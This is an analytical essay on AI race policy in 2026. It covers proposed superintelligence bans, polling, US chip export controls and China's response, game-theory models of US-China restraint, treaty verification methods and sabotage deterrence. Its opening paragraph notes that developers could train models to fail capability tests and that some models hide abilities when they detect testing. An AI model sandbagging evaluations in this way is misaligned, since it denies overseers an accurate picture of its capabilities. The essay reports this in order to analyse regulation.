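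Legislators still have a reason to list traits. A company can't know in advance whether its next model will be able to overthrow humanity, but it can test whether the model hacks into computers. However, lists encourage evasion. The 1994 US assault weapons ban relied partly on listed features, and manufacturers soon sold similar guns without them. An AI developer could likewise train a model to fail the official test for a banned ability, or the model could hide the ability on its own, as some models already do when they detect a test.

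David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacks the motives of the company heads. He suspects Amodei of "regulatory capture", here meaning the use of regulation to protect an early lead from newer rivals. The suspicion has some basis, since a charter system would favour firms that can afford lawyers and safety teams, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. But it doesn't explain Coxon, who gave up his stake in Anthropic, or the employees who endorsed a bill that could shut down their employers. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint. He asked when industry leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and rules that did so would not protect their lead.

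Sacks has a better point when he says that companies frightened by their own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission. Amodei answers that rivals would overtake a company that slowed down alone. This may well be true, but it is also convenient, because it lets each company continue at full speed while calling for everyone to slow down. Amodei could make his offer more believable by saying exactly what Anthropic would stop doing and which rivals would have to agree first.

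Trump and Johnson argue that American restraint would give China the lead. The strength of this argument depends on how long the restraint lasts. Estimates put Chinese models between 4 and 14 months behind American ones. If American developers paused and Chinese ones kept their present pace, China would catch up in about that time. A six-month pause would therefore erase much of the lead, and a pause of several years would erase all of it. Chinese progress would probably slow too, because some of it depends on American work, but nobody knows by how much.

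Amodei's plan accounts for the objection by including negotiations with China. The Sanders and Casar bill does so only partly, because its pause would start before any agreement existed. Casar acknowledges that people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause for this reason. Both sponsors would still prefer an agreement, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss one with Xi. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants a deal on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would not require either country to stop.

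Some eminent scientists in China share the concern and have signed the open letters, but their signatures do not show that the Chinese government would slow down. Still, fewer governments share Trump's position than his talk of a race implies. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi's position.

### What the public wants

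In an October 2026 poll reported in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in each.

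None of these questions was about whether Congress should ban anything. Someone can think AI is developing too fast because of electricity bills or lost jobs, and people who are "somewhat concerned" may be only mildly worried or worried enough to change their vote. The Future of Life Institute asked about superintelligence more directly in a poll of 2,000 American adults published with its 2025 statement. About 64 percent said superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute was campaigning for a ban, and the 64 percent includes both people who would accept superintelligence under conditions and people who never would. The result therefore supports the conditional ban in the statement better than the permanent one in the Sanders and Casar bill.

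Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In earlier surveys, Ipsos asked how people felt about products and services that use AI, a phrase more likely to bring to mind a phone assistant than superintelligence. Ipsos also interviews people online, and in countries such as China and India its respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population. The regional difference is therefore weak evidence about how people in Asia would view a ban on superintelligence, but it does suggest that Western politicians are under more public pressure to slow AI down than Chinese leaders are.

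## US chip controls and China's response

Since October 2022, the US government has tried to slow AI development in China by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these export controls. China now restricts the same trade, so Chinese developers need permission from both governments to buy Nvidia's better chips.

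### Which chips China can buy

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Exporting a data-centre chip to China generally requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H200 performs up to 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

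BIS has had to revise its thresholds because Nvidia designs products around them. The 2022 rules restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchange data with one another, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. When BIS dropped the link-speed test in 2023, the H800 needed a licence too.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to refuse nearly every application to export chips as fast as Nvidia's H200 to China. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy them, and the following month BIS began reviewing applications case by case. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this treatment to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Bandwidth matters because a processor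 running a large model often spends much of its time waiting for data.

AMD's MI325X has a higher TPP, at 20,800, and faster memory than Nvidia's H200, which is often described as the best chip that China may buy. But the H200 works with Nvidia's software, which makes it especially useful for training. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over the limit. Estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, imply a TPP of about 36,000 for the Blackwell B200.

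An exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that China and Macau will receive no more than half as many units as the United States. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on their way to China. The US government can then charge its 25 percent tariff on advanced chips imported for foreign customers (Mayer Brown, 2026).

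### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in another country. Since 2023, BIS had required a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them out. The New York Times reported such an arrangement for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

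A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the renting of computing power to Chinese companies by controlling the chips, which avoids the question of whether renting counts as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based in China or have an ultimate parent there. The same applies to Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one.

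Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s, or 330 B200s. At 40 percent of their top speed, the H200s would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Without triggering the rule, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to serve customers or run experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. It could rent from several unlinked sites, though training a single model across them would be difficult.

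The rule also applies when a data centre starts serving Chinese companies later, regardless of who exported the chips. Operators already above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies headquartered in the US. The same rule abolished the export category for AI model weights, five months after the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's models offline.

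### Why Washington restricts them

Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power to build and run frontier models for both military and civilian purposes. In the January rule, BIS cites the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule because it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

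None of these rules limits how much computing power an American company can use or what it can train, and the conditions on supply protect American developers' access to chips. Critics of the H200 sales also worry about American supply. The Institute for Progress estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times as much processing power. The estimate assumes that manufacturers cannot increase the supply of the memory both chips use. If the estimate is right, these sales slow American AI development slightly, which the institute presents as a drawback.

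The military reason is hard to reconcile with the list of approved buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD all have licences and are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences. The official case for these sales is commercial. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Washington has therefore been trying to deny China the newest chips while keeping Chinese developers dependent on slightly older ones.

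### What has reached China

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Later figures nonetheless show strong demand from Chinese companies. The first two rows below cover both Nvidia and AMD chips and come from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. The other rows cover H200s and come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report that relies partly on unnamed sources.

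| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies sought US permission to send to China | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 |
| Beijing might let in, as reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Several large internet companies have each received | About 10,000 |

The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes, so the H200 chips there have already left American control. They now need Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but must keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

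The 3.4 million figure probably overstates demand. An eight-chip H200 server cost roughly 2 million yuan on the unofficial market in late 2025, so 3.4 million chips would have cost around 850 billion yuan. Tencent and Alibaba together are spending at a rate of about 530 billion yuan a year. Companies that expect officials to ration chips also have good reason to ask for more than they need. Even so, the price of an H200 server had tripled by October 2026, which is hard to explain without a real shortage.

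Dealers in mainland China were also offering Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan each, although US rules bar those chips from China. Some must therefore be smuggled in, but the number is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

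### Effects on Chinese models

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to Reuters sources cited in The Business Times. If each new model still came out four months behind the American frontier, doubling the interval to a year would raise Moonshot's average lag from seven months to ten. The lag for China as a whole would grow less, because Chinese laboratories release models at different times. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) estimates that the gap could reach nine months, which is within the range of existing estimates.

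Moonshot's estimate is a forecast, and the rule is too new to have delayed any model by much. Zhipu missed its planned November release of its flagship, GLM-5.5. One source blamed this partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new limits on computing could push the release into 2027. Moonshot has responded to the same defences by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The slowdown therefore cannot be attributed to the chip rules alone.

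Nobody can observe what Chinese AI would look like without the controls. Chinese companies would have bought more and better chips, run more experiments and probably depended less on distillation, which suggests that the controls have widened the gap. But American companies would still have spent far more, and Chinese engineers might have worked less hard on efficiency. Zhipu says that its new GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size. The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The most plausible guess is that the controls have delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years, but will make the Chinese chip industry stronger later. The average gap since 2023 doesn't show whether the controls worked, because a steady gap could mean either that they failed or that they stopped China from catching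 up.

Since the summer, Beijing's own import limits have made the effect of US controls even harder to isolate. The H200s in Hong Kong have nearly 800 times the computing power that triggers the November rule, and China could relieve much of its laboratories' shortage by letting them in.

### Why Beijing is turning chips away

China's leaders apparently accept slower progress now in return for less dependence on American suppliers. Hsiao (2026), in *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies*, sees the import limits as part of a contest between American export leverage and China's push for self-reliance. According to the July reports, officials wanted companies to use H200s only for training and to prefer Chinese processors for running finished models. Officials evidently think domestic chips are good enough to run models but not yet to train them. Homemade chips have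 cornered the Chinese market, according to James's headline, but this is less impressive because the government is holding back their main competitor.

A rush for American chips was one of the signs that would have made Chan reconsider the view that Beijing is not racing to build AGI. Beijing has done close to the opposite, even though Chinese companies want the chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia chip that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices.

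Releasing open-weight models is another way around the chip shortage. If Moonshot had to serve every foreign user itself, it would need data centres full of chips it cannot get. Releasing the weights lets foreign companies run the model on their own chips, often Nvidia's, while Moonshot still gains users and influence. The controls gave Chinese companies one more reason to publish weights, a policy that already suited them. Xi backed open source in the same July speech in which he complained about "overstretching" national security.

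China has also started to restrict its own exports. In October 2025 it said it would require licences for foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, metals that chipmakers need. It suspended the requirement a month later, after Trump and Xi reached a trade truce. The October 2026 draft restricting 40 technologies would give officials similar power over some AI know-how. On 17 November China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington acted alone on remote computing, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

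### Whether controls help or hinder an agreement

Supporters argue that the controls give Washington bargaining power. Moonshot's forecast suggests that they do, since access to foreign data centres may be worth six months per release. But the United States has so far not used this power for safety. Its decision to sell H200s followed trade negotiations. The January rule's conditions cover supply, security and military use, but do not require Chinese buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

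A second argument is that a lead gives American developers time to make their systems safe. This works only if they are willing to give up some of the lead by slowing down, and Trump cites the lead over China as a reason not to. Some advocates also want the lead to last. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay Amodei published in January 2025, argues for strict enforcement partly because AI can help build better AI, which might turn a temporary American lead into a durable one. This is a coherent reason to support the controls, but a Chinese official who read it would not conclude that they were meant to buy time for safety research.

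Opponents say that the controls convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. Global Times' "Cold War" reply to Anthropic and TC260's inclusion of export controls among AI risks are some evidence of this distrust. American politicians also give Beijing reason for this suspicion. Moolenaar, for example, said that the best chips were not for sale to "our foremost enemy".

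Chinese warnings about loss of control became stronger during four years of chip controls, and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue with Trump in September while the controls were in force. Chinese regulators also wrote guidance on the danger for Chinese companies, which they would be unlikely to have done if they thought it was an American invention. They may well believe both that the danger is real and that Washington wants to hold China back. If so, Beijing could still agree to share information about accidents, but it would probably resist a cap on computing power, because a cap that preserved the present gap would look like another form of export control.

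If China responds to the November rule with trade restrictions, it will be treating the rule as one more trade dispute. Cancelling the AI dialogue would be much better evidence that the controls are hindering safety talks.

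## When rival governments would restrain themselves, and how they could check

Trump says that a country that slows down alone gives its rival the lead, and Amodei says the same about companies. Even if both are right, two governments might still be able to slow down together, depending on how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much they would mind losing, and how much they trust each other. A small game with invented numbers shows how these factors interact.

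### A game with two governments

Two governments each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60 points. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 10. A catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, leaves both with 0. A government that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so a race without a catastrophe is worth (100 + 10) ÷ 2 = 55 to each on average.

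Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if one government races and 30 percent if both do, because competition makes them careless. The table shows a government's average result from each choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Race | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.7 × 55 = 38.5 |

Each government does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (80 against 60) or races (38.5 against 8). Both therefore race and get 38.5, although each would get 60 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to hold back means little here, since each side gains by breaking it.

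Now suppose the chances of catastrophe are 50 and 60 percent.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Race | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.4 × 55 = 22 |

A government should now hold back if its rival does (60 against 50) and race if its rival races (22 against 5). This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

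60p + 5(1 − p) > 50p + 22(1 − p)

This simplifies to 27p > 17, so a government should hold back once it is more than about 63 percent sure of the other.

The prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt when the risk from racing alone passes 40 percent, because winning is then worth less than 60 on average. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, works through a similar game and notes that how bad it is to lose does not change this switching point, though it does change how much trust is needed. If losing were worth 40 instead of 10, a government facing the higher risks would need to be only about 44 percent sure that its rival would hold back. A promise to share the benefits of AI with the loser could therefore make restraint easier, if the loser believed it.

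Checks can help even when the risk of catastrophe is lower. In the first version of the game, suppose the rival has a probability d of catching a cheat early enough to join the race on equal terms. Cheating is then worth 80(1 − d) + 38.5d, which falls below 60 once d exceeds about 48 percent. Governments only moderately afraid of a catastrophe could still keep an agreement if they had about an even chance of catching each other in time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A government that expects to get 80 may therefore well end up with 38.5.

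The results depend on the payoffs as much as on the risks. Scoring a loss at 10 and a catastrophe at 0 treats defeat as almost as bad as extinction. If a catastrophe scored −100, racing alone at a 20 percent risk would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, no better than holding back. The game also leaves out third countries, companies, elections and any options between racing and stopping. Its biggest simplification is to assume that both governments know the chance of a catastrophe and agree on it.

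### What fuller models add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

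*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country can be ahead of the other. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and asks how bad the catastrophe would have to be, compared with the value of a safe win, before countries would pause. In the model, evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times that value. Between those thresholds, each should pause only if it trusts the other to do so. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the winner's benefit, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

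In one of their cases, the leading country pauses and the trailing country races because it sees a chance to overtake. American opponents of a pause expect China to do this. But the case also implies that the leader usually has more reason to pause than its rival, whereas the United States leads and its president is the one refusing to pause.

Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation is no reason to doubt the algebra, which anyone can check. The paper's evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control is weaker, because it relies largely on Biden's executive order and the founding of the two safety institutes. By the time the paper came out in May 2026, Trump had revoked the order and both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names.

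People may also respond to risk less than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants could choose unsafe development to move faster. They were about as likely to do so when the maximum risk to themselves was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. In analyses the researchers had not planned, unsafe choices depended on a player's position in the race and on what rivals had done. Unplanned analyses are more likely to find patterns by chance, and the participants were not governments. But if officials behave similarly, reassuring them about their rivals may reduce unsafe development more than warning them about the dangers of AI.

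### When information makes a race more dangerous

Reassurance requires information, but one of the oldest models of an AI race suggests that some information is harmful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

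Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that is 1 or more. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2, meaning that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

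| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information increases the danger because teams can see when cutting corners would benefit them. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can be careful when it is far ahead of the second team, but takes risks when the second team is close behind. The exception is that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little, though neither is ever safer than no information.

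This does not rule out inspections, even though inspectors collect information about rivals, because the teams in this model are always racing and have no agreement to check. In the two-government game, the useful information is whether the rival is holding back. An inspection system should therefore show each side whether the other is keeping the rules, and reveal as little as possible about how good the other's models are. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that secrecy about capability can get in the way of trust, so separating the two kinds of information won't work perfectly.

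### Governments that see different games

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Experts who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first country to build superintelligence to keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. AI that does AI research would widen a small lead until nobody could catch up, and the leader could then develop weapons or missile defences that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect equally rapid progress but predict that people will lose control of the superintelligence. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without giving any country decisive military superiority or ending civilisation.

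A person's doctrine determines which numbers go into the game. The table below again uses invented numbers. Mutual restraint is still worth 60, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a catastrophe is equally likely whether one government races or both do.

| Doctrine | Win / lose | Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 100 / 0 | 5% | 95 | 47.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
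| Extinction | 100 / 10 | 95% | 5 | 2.75 | Hold back if at least 4% sure of the rival |
| Replacement | 80 / 65 | 0% | 80 | 72.5 | Race, and both are better off |

A government that believes AI will bring dominance faces a prisoner's dilemma and would want strict enforcement before signing a treaty. One that believes AI will cause extinction needs little persuading to sign. One that holds the replacement doctrine sees no dilemma, because it expects two countries that both develop AI to do better than two that hold back, and it thinks a treaty against superintelligence would only forfeit the benefits.

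If the two governments hold different doctrines, the more confident one decides the outcome. A government that believes in dominance will race, and a government that fears extinction then does slightly better by racing too (2.75 against 0.5). The second government would gain far more by stopping its rival, which is one reason people have proposed sabotage.

Real people do not fit neatly into these groups. Amadori and colleagues repeatedly cite Amodei's essays for the dominance doctrine, although he now wants a joint slowdown. China's leaders seem closest to the replacement doctrine, despite their warnings about loss of control. Trump's position fits either dominance or replacement. Better treaty drafting is unlikely to persuade Trump or China's leaders to give up superintelligence unless they first change their minds about the risk.

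The dominance doctrine's own assumptions also give a reason to doubt it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that cared about survival would have good reason to fight before it lost. The race would then risk a war between great powers as well as loss of control. Their argument is strong against those who expect total victory over a passive opponent, but weak against those who expect only a modest advantage.

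### Whether giving up rules helps a country win

In the game, a government can only race or hold back. Most real decisions are smaller, such as whether to require a safety test that delays a model by a month. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the argument that countries must drop such rules to stay ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), he calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says that each of its three promises is false.

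The first promise is a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread quickly: the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. A lead can therefore shrink, but test percentages exaggerate how close two developers are once both score near the top. Measured in time, the gap has lasted for years, and even a few months might matter a lot if believers in dominance are right about AI automating AI research.

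The second promise is that fewer rules mean faster innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. The claim about Tesla and BYD is too strong, since a review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. But small effects still support his main point, because a rule that barely slows development is worth having even if it prevents only a few accidents. American developers' trouble with unpublished requirements in the summer of 2026 also supports his claim that clear rules reduce uncertainty.

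The third promise is greater national security, but Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier soon, biological weapons easier later, and loss of control more likely in the long run. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would leave less time for alignment research and encourage secrecy, which would make public debate about the risks harder.

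Abiri's case is much stronger for ordinary safety rules than for a pause. A government gives up little by requiring tests and incident reports, so it can do this without waiting for its rival. The same reasoning doesn't support halting the training of frontier models, because a government that stopped alone would lose the lead.

### How to check what a rival is doing

Each government would want evidence that its rivals were complying with the larger kinds of restraint. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm that a country used its declared computing power as it said, and that it has no large supply of undeclared chips. The paper considers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so its methods would not intrude on small users.

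To deal with undeclared chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a chip register, in which the key companies in the supply chain would register their factories with a central verifier. This is practical because so few companies are involved. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. But a register of new chips would miss the millions already sold, including those smuggled into China. It would also depend on China's honesty about its own growing chip industry.

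Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removes, adds or rewires them, but a camera cannot show whether a chip is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors also have to find the data centres. According to the paper proposing the treaty, one with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. It describes detection as uncertain for 1,000 chips and likely to be quite difficult for fewer than 100.

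Power monitoring helps show whether declared work accounts for everything a data centre did. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on a small computer cluster that both sides trust, estimate how much electricity the whole job should have used, and compare this with the meter reading. Unexplained electricity use would suggest hidden work. An operator could try to hide this work by exaggerating how much computing a permitted job needed, so the inspectors' estimates would have to be precise. Researchers have not yet solved all the technical problems with this method.

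Other devices could provide more information. A tap on the cables between chips could record the data passing through them, and security features inside the chips could log the chips' work. But both governments would be reluctant to let a foreign device read their companies' network traffic, and China has little reason to trust a log produced by an American chip. The treaty proposal cites an estimate that chip features able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

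Whistleblowing needs no new technology. The treaty proposal estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work, so a large secret project would need people whose absence others might notice. Interviews and ordinary spying can add to what whistleblowers report. Baker and colleagues point out that these methods depend on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. A government that planned to cheat would choose loyal staff, and an engineer who reported a secret military project might face prosecution for treason.

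Each method is weak alone, but several together could be good enough. If three checks each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation in time, and they failed independently, at least one would succeed about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³), which is above the 48 percent needed in the low-risk game. But the failures may not be independent, because a state that set out to cheat would try to defeat all three checks at once.

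None of these methods detects a better algorithm on a researcher's laptop. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three a year, according to research cited in the treaty proposal. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in just over two years. Any limit on computing power therefore becomes less protective unless governments keep lowering it or also restrict research.

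### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* does both. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a full agreement to show what a halt would require. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, until scientists have a convincing record of solving alignment problems.

The main limits are on training:

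- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Runs above 10²² operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.

DeepSeek trained V3, a model near the frontier in 2025, with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would prohibit new models on that scale. Companies could keep running the models they have.

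To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. By comparison, the American export rule of November 2026 starts at the equivalent of about 760 H200s, which have almost the same processing speed as H100s. The treaty would also ban the design of faster AI chips and research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, but it would allow work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

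An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would control the system. A technical body under it would keep the registers, adjust the limits and coordinate inspections. Other countries could join, and those that did not would lose access to AI chips.

A country suspected of cheating would have five days to explain. Penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy data centres to stop another country, even one that never signed, from building superintelligence. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression.

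The treaty has a serious weakness: a surprise inspection requires the agreement of the whole Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. Each country would still have its own spies, and a blocked inspection would look suspicious. But in a dispute between these two main members, the official process could easily fail and leave the accusing country to choose between doing nothing and attacking. This weakness may be unavoidable, since neither government is likely to accept inspections it cannot refuse.

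A second problem follows from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result that a race is most dangerous when each side knows more about how close the other is. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, including information about approved training runs. That would reassure them while the treaty lasted, but if the treaty broke down, each would know more about the other's progress.

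Progress since 2025 has also weakened the plan. The plan argued that limits on training would be enough because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories. A halt that let companies keep using today's models would require monitoring what those models work on, which the plan predicted would be harder than monitoring training.

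Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, objects to any such treaty. In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argues that "breakout" is too easy because the incentive to dash for superintelligence is too strong. The treaty would use inspections and the threat of force to deter breakout. In the game, breaking out is also tempting only to a government that puts the risk of catastrophe fairly low. A government that put it above 40 percent would not want to break out if its rival held back. Aschenbrenner is therefore right about the governments of 2026, but not necessarily about governments that have just seen a major AI accident.

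The authors admit their plan would give up useful AI and the United States' lead, risk leaking secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say there is no political will for it yet, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is at most a step of that kind. Governments could use the same verification methods for a milder rule, such as a requirement to test models before release for their ability to help with weapons of mass destruction.

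### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments can restrain one another without a treaty. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which countries sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Rivals might begin by spying and secretly corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. In their account, no country makes the attempt because each expects its rivals to respond this way.

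The three authors believe the major powers are already roughly in this position, since data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. They want governments to make the threat clearer and build data centres away from cities.

Deterrence works in the first version of the game. Suppose sabotage succeeds half the time and, when it does, leaves the racing country with 30 points instead of 80. Racing alone is then worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 points on average, less than the 60 the country gets by holding back. Neither side has to trust the other or let in inspectors, which makes deterrence attractive to governments that would never sign the MIRI treaty.

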